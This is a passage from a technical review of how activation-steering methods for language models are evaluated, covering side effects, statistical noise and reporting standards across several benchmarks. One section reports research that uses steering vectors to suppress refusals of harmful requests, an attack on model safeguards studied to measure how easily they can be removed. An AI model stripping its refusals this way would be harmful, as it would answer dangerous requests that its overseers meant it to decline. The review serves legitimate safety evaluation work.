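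The other three measure how well steering transfers to other languages, how much of its effect remains with fewer training examples, and how much it depends on the choice of examples.

Each side effect is the change in score from the unsteered model on the same questions. Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects into a composite by first dividing each loss by the full range of its scale. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 on the 0-to-2 scale counts as 0.1, the same as a fall in MMLU accuracy from 60% to 50%. The composite is the unweighted average of the eleven values, with improvements counted as negative losses.

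On both models, any activation method that expressed the target more strongly than a model-written prompt also did more composite damage. A-PSR, the all-layer method from *Steer Like the LLM*, came closest to the prompt in overall score. It raised the target rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite damage of 0.11 and 0.12. Trained methods generally had better trade-offs between expression and damage than methods that compute a direction from average activations or take one from an SAE.

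A-PSR can express a target more strongly than the written prompt does, so prompting is not always better. An operator who needs very strong expression and can tolerate the damage may prefer A-PSR.

On the smaller model, some methods raised MMLU accuracy at low strength. Reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the improvement came from the particular direction rather than from any small disturbance.

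### Two prompts, fewer examples and other languages

SteerScope's two prompting baselines behave differently. The first uses a prompt that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for each target. The second uses a fixed instruction to include content related to the target, even where it makes no sense. The table gives results for the larger model, with gains and losses relative to the unsteered model. The overall score is AxBench's.

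| Method | Target gain | Relevance lost | Overall gain | Overall gain with 24 examples | Share of overall gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Fixed sentence | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 86% |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 0.91 | 96% |
| Hypernetwork (HyperSteer) | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 76% |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 76% |
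| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 94% |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 88% |

The fixed sentence had the largest target gain of any method, but its answers were much less relevant to the question than those of the written prompt. A-PSR came close to that gain while losing less than half as much relevance. If the fixed sentence had been the only prompting baseline, A-PSR would have looked much stronger.

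A-PSR also beats both prompts on the overall score, which seems to conflict with SteerScope's main result. The results differ because AxBench's score counts damage only to relevance and fluency. If A-PSR's losses in those two are similar across all 500 targets, they would make up only about a ninth of its composite damage on the larger model, and most of the damage would be in abilities and safety.

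With 24 training examples per target, the written prompt scores higher overall than A-PSR on both models. The 24-example test used different questions and always took the most probable token, so small differences between the two columns mean little. LoRA's fall from 0.69 to 0.09 is too large for these changes to explain, but Yang and colleagues did keep the strength and training settings they had chosen for 144 examples.

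In a separate test with 6 to 72 examples, HyperSteer and DiffMean kept a relatively large share of their full effect with the fewest examples, while A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more data. HyperSteer had the advantage of training on other targets. DiffMean's full effect was small, so it is still a weak choice when examples are few.

For the language test, Yang and colleagues asked the same questions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using the steering strength they had chosen in English. The targets usually carried over well to the other languages, but the answers got worse. With RePS on the smaller model, a test that checked only for the target would have missed this. The target gain barely changed, from 0.92 in English to an average of 0.89 in the other four languages, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.48 to 0.82 and the loss of fluency from 0.17 to 0.43.

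The share of its English gain that a method keeps in other languages can make a weak method look strong. On the larger model, a linear classifier's direction kept the highest share, 123%, but its overall gain in English was only 0.21. Its average gain in the other languages was 0.26, about a quarter of the written prompt's.

### How far to trust the composite

Yang and colleagues also tested unequal weights by drawing a million random sets for the eleven metrics. For each set, they checked whether any other method, at any setting, had both higher efficacy and less damage than the written prompt. When every set of weights was equally likely, in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger, none did. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figures were 89% and 92%. So the result hardly depends on the weights, unless an operator cares about only one or two kinds of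 damage.

No choice of fixed weights prevents cancellation, though. Suppose steering makes a model comply more readily with everything. The share of harmful requests it answers rises by 20 points, and the share of harmless requests it wrongly refuses falls by 20 points. Under equal weights the two changes cancel, and the composite shows no damage. Even without cancellation, a rise of 55 points in harmful requests answered adds only 0.05 to the composite. Changes in safety should therefore have their own plot and limit.

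Dividing by the full range of each scale also gives some metrics more influence than others. Fluency can fall from 2 to 0, a loss of 1.0. A model that scores 60% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, can lose only about 0.35 before it is guessing. On TruthfulQA, which has two options here, a model that starts at 60% can lose only about 0.10. Evaluators could instead divide each loss by the gap between the unsteered score and chance, so that 1.0 always means the ability is gone. This works badly when the unsteered model is close to chance on a test, and evaluators should probably drop that test for that model.

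Choosing the strengths on the scoring questions is less of a concern. It could slightly inflate the figures in the table above, but the main result doesn't depend on it, because the comparison with prompting includes every strength. Most activation methods were tested at 14 strengths and didn't beat a single untuned prompt at any of them.

Two other limits matter more. The models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the gap may be a different size in newer ones. Every single-layer method also edits layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger, so a method that works best at another layer may look worse than it is.

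### Side effects on safety

A steering vector can change how a model flatters users or judges moral questions without affecting its arithmetic. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured these changes for five activation methods on 18 datasets, grouped into nine areas of safety. The main models were Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Steering was used to reduce five behaviours: refusal of harmful requests, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. Reducing refusals is an attack on the model's safeguards, included to test how easily steering can remove them.

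Three of the methods add a vector. The other two, DIM and ACE, remove the part of each activation that lies along a mean-difference direction. Only ACE then restores the average level found in examples without the behaviour. Siu and colleagues chose the layer and strength on validation data and discarded any setting with a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions.

They measured success as a share of the possible improvement:

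effectiveness = (steered score − unsteered score) / (1 − unsteered score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. For side effects they took the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes)

If four other scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement is √(200/4), or about 7 points. Unlike in SteerScope's composite, opposite changes can't cancel out. The drawback is that an improvement counts the same as an equal amount of harm.

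Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2 points for every type of target. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, changed most, along with moral and political judgments. The largest effects were these:

- Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%.
- Suppressing refusals reduced accuracy on everyday moral questions by up to 26%.
- Reducing hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model and up to 28% to the left in another.

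These results are the extremes from a large grid of methods, targets and models, so they show what can happen rather than what usually does. Each social measure uses about 110 prompts and relies on GPT-4o's verdicts, and Siu and colleagues treat these measures as indicative trends. They cut answers off at 64 tokens. They didn't test prompting, so it is unclear whether a prompt with the same aim would have had fewer side effects.

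Without the limit on KL divergence, steering was more effective at suppressing refusals and reducing hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how safe the same method is if only one of them used such a limit.

Another way to limit side effects is to apply the edit only when the prompt resembles those the vector is meant for. For refusals, this worked about as well as unfiltered steering and had side effects close to those of filtered steering. It worked less well for bias, because the test prompts looked too much like ordinary instructions and the edit switched on when it shouldn't have. A paper that adds such a switch to its own method should also add it to the baselines.

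Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement to get one number per method, but this ratio can hide a weak effect. One method, LAT, scored above 7 for reducing bias on two models, similar to ACE's scores for suppressing refusals. But no successful bias edit closed more than 20% of the gap, while ACE closed more than half of it for refusals on two of the three models. A method with an effectiveness of 0.04 and an entanglement of 0.005 would have a ratio of 8 and be nearly useless. The plot avoids this problem by showing effectiveness and entanglement separately.

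### Lost accuracy at a default setting

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found much larger losses in reasoning. They tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a written request such as "be funny" into edits to several SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects, writing out their reasoning before each answer. They tested 14 behaviours, and GPT-4o-mini rated each answer for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

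| Model | Condition | Behaviour (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No steering | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B | No steering | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by an average of 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger. The loss varied widely between behaviours. On the smaller model, accuracy fell only to 61% for "concise", but to 32% for "humorous" and 25% for "educational", about what guessing would give. Sprejer and colleagues counted any response without a marked answer as wrong, so part of the loss comes from responses that broke down before giving one.

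The paper concludes that simple prompting has the best overall balance. But on the 70B model, the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 and did almost no damage, so it sits next to the unsteered model on the plot. A stronger prompt would have been a better test. The clearest result in the table is on the 8B model, where combining the prompt with Auto Steer scores higher than Auto Steer alone in all three columns.

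The study also tests Auto Steer at only one strength, the vendor's default. This is useful for customers who never change the default, but it doesn't show how behaviour and damage vary with strength. A lower strength might keep much of the behaviour with far less damage. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which low strengths changed behaviour while preserving abilities, and higher strengths did increasing damage.

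The strength probably also explains much of the gap between these losses and the 2 points or less that Siu and colleagues found for reasoning. Their filter discards any edit that disturbs ordinary text too much, and Auto Steer's default had no such check. Siu and colleagues also asked for an immediate answer, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning under steering can go wrong at any of several hundred tokens. Damage tests should therefore include tasks that need long written reasoning if the operator's users will ask for it.

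### One fixed setting and three tests

An operator can't retune the strength every time a user phrases a question differently. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore choose one strength per method and model on separate calibration data, then keep it for everything else. The method has to pass three gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | The average probability of the target answer is at least 0.70 and has risen by at least 0.15. Accuracy has risen by at least 5 points, and results are stable. |
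| Ability | Average accuracy on four general benchmarks has fallen by no more than 2 points. |
| Robustness | The probability of the target answer stays at 80% or more of its normal value, even in the worst of six changed conditions. |

The changed conditions are an assigned role, a rule that opposes the target, options labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B, translation into Chinese, a question encoded in Base64 (which turns text into a string of letters and digits), and a vector rebuilt from a tenth of the training data. All the tests are multiple choice.

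Only CAA and ITI went through all six conditions, and only for refusal. The table shows the results.

| Model | Method | Target probability, before and after steering | Change in ability (points) | Lowest share kept | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | CAA | 0.65 → 0.77 | +1.5 | 66% | ability |
| | ITI | 0.65 → 0.77 | −11.3 | 66% | none |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | CAA | 0.67 → 0.75 | −0.5 | 64% | ability |
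| | ITI | 0.67 → 0.75 | −6.0 | 65% | none |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CAA | 0.62 → 0.66 | −1.8 | 76% | ability |
| | ITI | 0.62 → 0.65 | −7.3 | 75% | none |
| Gemma 7B | CAA | 0.42 → 0.58 | +0.3 | 83% | ability, robustness |
| | ITI | 0.42 → 0.64 | −5.3 | 72% | none |

Every combination failed the control gate, but for different reasons. With CAA, the probability rose enough on Gemma but stayed below 0.70. On Llama 2 7B, it ended above 0.70 but rose by only 0.12. The other two methods, both based on principal components, weren't in this comparison but could do more damage. On Llama 2 7B, one of them lowered scores by an average of 20 points on reading comprehension and 14 on MMLU across eight behaviours.

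CAA passes the ability gate and ITI fails it, but Ding and colleagues chose the strengths only for control. In the invented example, method A would fail a 5-point limit at its high setting but passes at its medium setting with an efficacy of 1.0. ITI might likewise have passed at a lower strength. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that one setting per method doesn't show the full trade-off.

The robustness results depend almost entirely on Base64. Without that condition, seven of the eight combinations would pass the gate, and only ITI on Llama 2 7B would fail. With Base64, the target probability fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 in all eight cases, about what a model would give if it couldn't read the question and guessed between two options. The published tables don't include results for the unsteered model on the same encoded questions, so they don't show whether the steering failed or the model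 couldn't decode the text.

The one pass is also misleading. CAA passed on Gemma because it kept 83% of its target probability, but that probability started at only 0.58 and fell to 0.48. On Llama 2 7B, CAA failed because it kept only about two-thirds, falling from 0.77 to 0.51, even though it ended higher than on Gemma.

The results for individual behaviours probably also contain a copying error, because on Llama 2 7B all fifteen figures for hallucination are identical to those for corrigibility.

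A better measure of robustness is how much of the gain over the unsteered model survives:

share of gain kept = gain on changed inputs / gain on normal inputs

Each gain is the difference between the steered and unsteered models' results on the same inputs, as in SteerScope's language test. If a vector raises mentions of the bridge from 0% to 60% on ordinary laundry questions, and from 0% to 45% on questions full of typing errors, it has kept 75% of its gain. The researcher should run the damage tests on the misspelled questions too, because the SteerScope results suggest that typing errors may harm the laundry advice more than they reduce mentions of the bridge.

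## Telling a real difference from noise across prompts, seeds and models

Even when two methods get the same data, the same search for settings and the same judge, one can score higher by luck. The order might reverse with other questions, other training examples or another model. To tell whether a lead is real, a researcher needs to know how much the scores vary when the methods stay the same.

### Where the variation comes from

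| Source | What can change on a rerun | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | One method suits the bridge and another suits baseball | Test many targets |
| Prompts | Laundry questions happen to be easier than tax questions | Ask several questions per target |
| Training examples | Another 72 pairs give a different vector | Rebuild the vector from other random draws |
| Random seeds | Training starts elsewhere, or the model samples other words | Repeat the training and the generation |
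| Judge | The same answer gets a 1 and then a 2 | Rate the answers again, also with a second judge |
| Model | A vector that works in Gemma fails in Llama | Repeat the test on other model families |

How the questions are split between tuning and testing matters too, and moved one RePS score by up to 0.075.

Some of this noise averages out in a large test. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues ran the judge at a temperature of 1.0, so it could rate the same answer differently if run again. Across 2,500 answers per method, these random errors nearly cancel out.

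### Why the target is usually the unit

The claim that one method steers better than another covers targets in general, including those nobody tested. The tested targets are a sample, and the uncertainty depends mainly on how many there are. Extra answers about the same target reduce that uncertainty less than extra targets do, because they all share one vector and one strength, and a poor vector makes all of them worse.

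For a claim about the bridge alone, the questions are the sample, so each question is one unit of analysis. Suppose a vector succeeds on 70 of 100 questions and a prompt on 60. On 20 questions only the vector succeeds, and on 10 only the prompt does. The vector leads by 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10.6 points, so even this lead could be due to chance.

### The paired bootstrap

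The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by drawing new samples from the targets already tested. It is paired when both methods are scored on the same targets. For methods A and B on 500 targets, it works like this:

1. For each target, average each method's scores over the test questions and subtract B's average from A's. This gives 500 differences.
2. Draw 500 targets at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some targets come up several times and others not at all.
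3. Average the differences of the drawn targets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 averages.
5. Sort them and drop the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The remaining range is the 95% interval for A's lead.

On five targets, the differences between two steering methods' scores might be 0.6, 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.26. Resampling the five targets with replacement shows how much that average depends on the choice of targets. One draw could contain the first target twice and leave out the second, for an average of 0.32. Another could contain the third and fifth twice and the second once, for an average of 0.02. If the interval calculated from many such draws excludes zero, the choice of targets is an unlikely explanation for the better method's lead.

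Pairing scores by target matters because some targets are hard for every method. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 across targets, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.65. The differences between paired scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Ignoring the pairing would give 0.85 instead, and a much wider interval.

The bootstrap interval covers only variation between targets. If a method trains a separate vector for each target, that variation includes much of the luck in training. But a hypernetwork or an SAE is trained once for all the targets, so a lucky run could raise all 500 scores together, and the interval wouldn't reflect it. The interval also doesn't cover how the results would change with another judge or model.

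### How many targets are enough

A simple formula gives nearly the same answer as the bootstrap when there are many targets:

95% margin = 1.96 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of targets. If we assume s is 0.5, the margin is 0.04 with 500 targets and 0.22 with 20. With 20 targets, the true margin is slightly wider because s is uncertain.

Collecting more answers per target reduces only part of s. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 and each method gives five independent answers per target, sampling noise contributes 2 × 0.6² / 5 = 0.144 to the variance of 0.25. The remaining 0.106 comes from differences between targets, and more answers per target won't reduce it.

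| Targets | Answers per target and method | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.04 |

The second and third rows use the same number of answers, but the third is twice as precise. Treating the 1,000 answers in the second row as independent would give a margin of about 0.06, less than half the true one.

One comparison in AxBench has too few targets and relies on averages taken over different sets of targets. Wu and colleagues had limited resources, so they ran full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and only on the first 20 targets.

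| Method | 2B, layer-10 targets | 2B, layer-20 targets | Average of these two | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 20 targets | 0.637 | 0.714 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| LoRA, 500 targets | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.615 |

Full fine-tuning leads LoRA by 0.061 in the published averages, but LoRA's average also includes the larger model, where it scored lower. On the two settings they share, the lead is 0.037, and on one of them the methods are tied. With 20 targets in each setting, or 40 in all, the margin of error is about 0.15, four times the lead.

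Full fine-tuning has no steering layer, so the 0.077 difference between its two scores should come only from the targets and randomness in training. Prompting also has no steering layer, and its scores in the same two settings differ by only 0.033, but with 500 targets in each.

The win rates against SAEs are just as fragile. Full fine-tuning won on 90.0% and 87.5% of targets, and LoRA on 85.0% and 83.4%. Full fine-tuning was run on only 20 targets, so one target is 5 percentage points and each lead is about one target. LoRA was run on all 500, so a fairer comparison could use its average on the same 20 without any new training.

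Even with 500 targets, some differences can be too small to distinguish from noise. DiffMean beat SAEs by 0.12 and 0.13 at the earlier layer of each model, but by only 0.03 and 0.02 at the later layers, which is within a margin of error of 0.04. The true margin of error may be smaller here, because both methods often score zero and their differences may vary less than assumed. Wu and colleagues report a significance test for detection, but their main steering table has no intervals, so readers can't tell from it whether the smaller leads are real.

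### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector's average effect on a target can hide large differences between inputs. One vector might raise a score by 0.5 on every question, while another raises it by 2 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 0.5, but an operator would probably prefer the first.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for this pattern in CAA using 40 multiple-choice datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the logit (the raw score a model converts into a probability) of the answer showing the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. If the difference is 0.6 at a strength of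 −1, 1.0 without steering and 1.4 at a strength of 1, the slope is 0.4. A negative slope means that steering moves that question the wrong way.

The slopes varied widely in every dataset, and in several almost half were negative. A negative slope means a move in the wrong direction, but such a move doesn't always change which answer the model picks.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. In one corrigibility dataset, steering worked better when the matching answer was B, and in a self-awareness dataset it worked better when the matching answer was A. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data, so balancing doesn't remove this bias. Researchers who use multiple-choice tests should therefore report the effect separately for each letter.

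They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that steered well without these instructions tended to steer well with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the average effect was weaker with the instructions, particularly in Qwen. A test with a single prompt format can therefore overstate how well a vector works in use.

### Training examples and the geometry behind reliability

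*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of training prompt on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. The types differed in whether the prompt ended with an answer, included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or included five examples. Each vector came from 250 training samples, and each test used 500 others.

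All seven prompt types worked on average, and none was clearly best. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, though this ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. The vectors were often quite different, with the cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour ranging from 0.07 to 0.86.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis posted in 2026, compares the prompt types more closely. The prompt types' average effects were correlated across datasets, above 0.8 for many pairs. Across individual questions, the correlations were much lower, and some were negative. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore help on different questions.

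The thesis also measures how much a vector depends on the choice of training examples. Braun drew 25 random subsets of each size and compared the resulting vectors with one built from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the 500 pairs include the subset. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from only 5 to 30 samples varied so much within a prompt type that the variation hid any difference between types. Researchers who test CAA with few examples should repeat the test with several random draws, but a redraw changes little with 250 samples.

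Two measurements of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer reliably:

- Directional agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference of each training pair. It is high when the pairs all point roughly the same way.
- Separability is d′, the measure that Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers.

Higher values of either measure went with larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. In the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. In the six least steerable, about half did.

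Disagreement between pairs also makes the steering vector shorter, because opposing differences cancel when averaged. If the individual differences are on average R times as long as the steering vector, their average cosine with it, weighted by length, is 1/R. R was about 2 in the most steerable datasets, which gives a cosine of about 0.5, and above 4 in the least steerable, which gives a cosine below 0.25.

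These measurements need no steering runs, so a researcher can make them before seeing any scores. They can show whether a set of targets consists mostly of easy cases for CAA, which would bias the comparison in its favor. They can't replace the steering test, because the evidence for them comes from one method, one model and multiple-choice questions, and they predict results for datasets rather than for individual inputs.

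### Three methods on many more models

Testing more targets on one model can't show that a result holds for another model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three methods that earlier papers had tried on only a few models. The study covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

DoLa tries to make answers more factual by comparing the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. The original paper reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% on Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% on Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same on five models and fell on three, by up to 5 points. These results use the best settings found for each model, so poor settings are unlikely to explain why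 the other eight didn't improve.

A scoring error also accounted for part of the original gain. On a second TruthfulQA measure, the original paper reported that Llama 7B rose from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found that the paper had treated raw scores as log-probabilities, which can favour answers of a certain length. After they corrected this, the score rose only to 0.52.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. For a task such as naming a country's capital, the researcher runs the model on prompts with examples and extracts a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds it to the model's activations. A task vector is the activation at one layer, and it replaces the model's own activation there. The model is then tested on the task without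 examples. The table shows how often, across all combinations of model and task, the model recovered a given share of the accuracy it had with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

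Even with the best of many settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy in about a quarter of cases. Each function-vector test had only 50 word pairs, so a single result could easily be off by 10 points. Errors of that size can't explain failures this large and common, and picking the highest score makes the results too optimistic, if anything. Task vectors did better on larger models and worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

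These results seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, who concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. They found that steering tended to work well on the same datasets in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But a rank correlation can be high even when one model responds much more weakly than the other. Tan and colleagues also compared only two models, and they used CAA, which Da Silva and colleagues did not test. Both studies give good reason to report each model separately. Results from two sizes of Gemma-2 can show whether size matters within that family, but they provide little evidence about Llama or Qwen.

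### Noise in the benchmark itself

Repeating an evaluation while changing only the random seed shows how much of a score is noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this for SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAE quality. The study doesn't cover AxBench, but the same check works for any steering benchmark.

Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs with one run each have to differ by about

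2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The factor is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts with 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Classifying texts with 1 feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
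| Removing a misleading association, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Disabling one classifier but not others, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score. An SAE's score on this test could therefore rise by 50%, from 0.094 to 0.141, through noise alone.

The random seed used in training adds more variation. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured how well the SAE reconstructs activations. On nine metrics, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. If the four variants were equally good, this would happen by chance 37.5% of the time (4 × 3 × 2 out of 4³), so a win on a single seed is very weak evidence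 that a variant is better.

A test with low noise can still be invalid. With 500 features, scores on the last two tests fell as the SAEs trained for longer, so these tests could consistently score a worse SAE higher.

### What a paper should report

At a minimum, a paper that claims one steering method beats another should include the following:

- The number of targets, test questions per target, training runs and models behind every average. If a method ran on fewer targets or models than its rivals, the paper compares them only on the ones they share.
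- The average paired difference from the strongest baseline, with a 95% interval from resampling targets, or questions if there is only one target.
- The share of targets on which the new method wins, and the share of inputs that steering moves the wrong way.
- Results from at least three random draws of the training examples and three training seeds, for the new method and the strongest baseline. The paper gives each result as well as the average. If retraining a shared part such as an SAE costs too much, it says that the interval leaves out this source of luck.
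- The judge's version and temperature, and how much the gap between the methods changes when the judge rates the same answers again.
- Results for at least two model families, listed separately, including any model on which the method failed.
- A file with every method's score on every target, so that other researchers can compute the intervals themselves and add new methods to the same comparison.

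## Checking a published improvement

Few papers report everything on that list, so a reader usually has to judge a claim from incomplete evidence. Five steps, taken in order, find most of the problems:

1. Restate the claim in one sentence that names the task, the model, the score and the rival. "Our method outperforms prompting" may become "on Gemma-2 9B, averaged over 500 topics, the method scored 0.05 higher than one prompt written by GPT-4o-mini".
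2. List everything else that differs between the method and its rival, such as the layers edited, the training data, the training objective and the judge. Check whether the researchers ran the rival or copied its score.
3. Find out how they chose the settings, including which questions they used and how many candidates each method had. This is often in an appendix.
4. Look for damage tests at the strength that produced the headline score, and for a null control.
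5. Name the cheapest rerun that could overturn the claim. It may only take a new average over published scores. One more prompt costs a little more, and retraining a baseline costs the most.

| Fault | How it shows in a paper | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied baseline | The rival's score comes from an earlier paper | Rerun the rival on the same targets |
| Weak prompt | One short template serves every target | Try as many prompts as strengths |
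| Badly tuned rival | The rival runs at default settings | Give every method the same number of trials |
| Extra information | Only one method uses an SAE, other targets or a stronger model | Give every method the same pool |
| Oracle score | The tuning and test questions are the same | Tune on half the questions and score the other half |
| Selected targets | Some targets disappear before scoring | Score the full original list |
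| Broken starting point | The unsteered model does far worse than usual | Run it at its developer's recommended settings |
| Hidden damage | Only the target score appears | Plot efficacy against each loss |
| No null control | The only reference is the unsteered model | Add many random directions of matched size |
| Lenient scoring | Off-topic answers earn points | Score relevance and fluency for each answer |
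| Noise | A small lead has no interval | Resample the paired differences between targets |
| Bundled changes | Several components change at once | Swap one component at a time |

### Prompt steering replacement

Prompt steering replacement (PSR), from *Steer Like the LLM*, is an activation edit trained to imitate a steering prompt. The uneven changes that a prompt makes to the activations are largest at sentence boundaries and where the answer could turn towards or away from the target. Heyman and Vandeputte imitate them with a strength that varies by token:

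h' = h + α × g(h) × z, where g(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Here z is the steering vector, and g(h) computes a strength from the token's own activation. If w · h + b is 3, the activation moves by 3αz, but if it is −1, the activation doesn't move. S-PSR makes this edit at one layer, and A-PSR makes it at every layer.

The researchers train the edit on answers that successfully express the target, adjusting w, b and z until the edited activations are close to the prompted ones. An alternative objective is to make those answers more probable, without matching the activations.

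On AxBench's layer-20 targets, A-PSR scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma-2 model and 1.120 on the larger, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting in the original AxBench paper. The lead is large on the smaller model, at 0.140, but on the larger model it is 0.045, about the same as the 0.04 margin of error estimated for 500 targets.

A-PSR also differs from a simple steering vector in that its strength varies by token, it acts at all layers, and it learns from activations. Heyman and Vandeputte tested every combination of these differences, so readers can separate their effects.

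| Layers | Trained to match | 2B, constant strength | 2B, varying strength | 9B, constant strength | 9B, varying strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | text | 0.504 | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| One | activations | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| All | text | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.757 | 0.827 |
| All | activations | 0.783 | 0.871 | 1.053 | 1.120 |

On AxBench, varying the strength by token, the idea A-PSR is named for, adds only about 0.04 on average on each model. Editing all layers instead of one adds about 0.33 on the smaller model and 0.16 on the larger. So most of A-PSR's advantage over a single-layer vector comes from the extra layers, and on the larger model also from training on activations.

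The persona test covers three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), with 20 evaluation questions each. The researchers adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100. This is a good design because it prevents a method from gaining points by damaging the text. All the activation methods in this table learned from activations:

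| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| All layers, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| S-PSR | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| S-PSR, coherence lowered to 80 | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

A-PSR beats the prompt on all three models, but two of the leads are about one point, which is too small to rely on with three traits. At equal coherence, S-PSR is 21 points behind the prompt on Llama 3.1 and 11 behind on Qwen. In the last row it seems to beat the prompt on two models, as Heyman and Vandeputte point out, but the prompted answers there evidently had coherence above 80, since every activation method scored lower when it had to match them.

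Prompting did better than the activation methods on IFEval's formatting instructions. On Gemma-2 9B, the prompt reached 85.7% and the best activation method reached 71.9%. On the two smallest models tested, A-PSR was within 4 points of the prompt, slightly ahead on one and behind on the other. For several instruction types, training hardly brought the edited activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that a single direction per layer can't reproduce what the prompt does.

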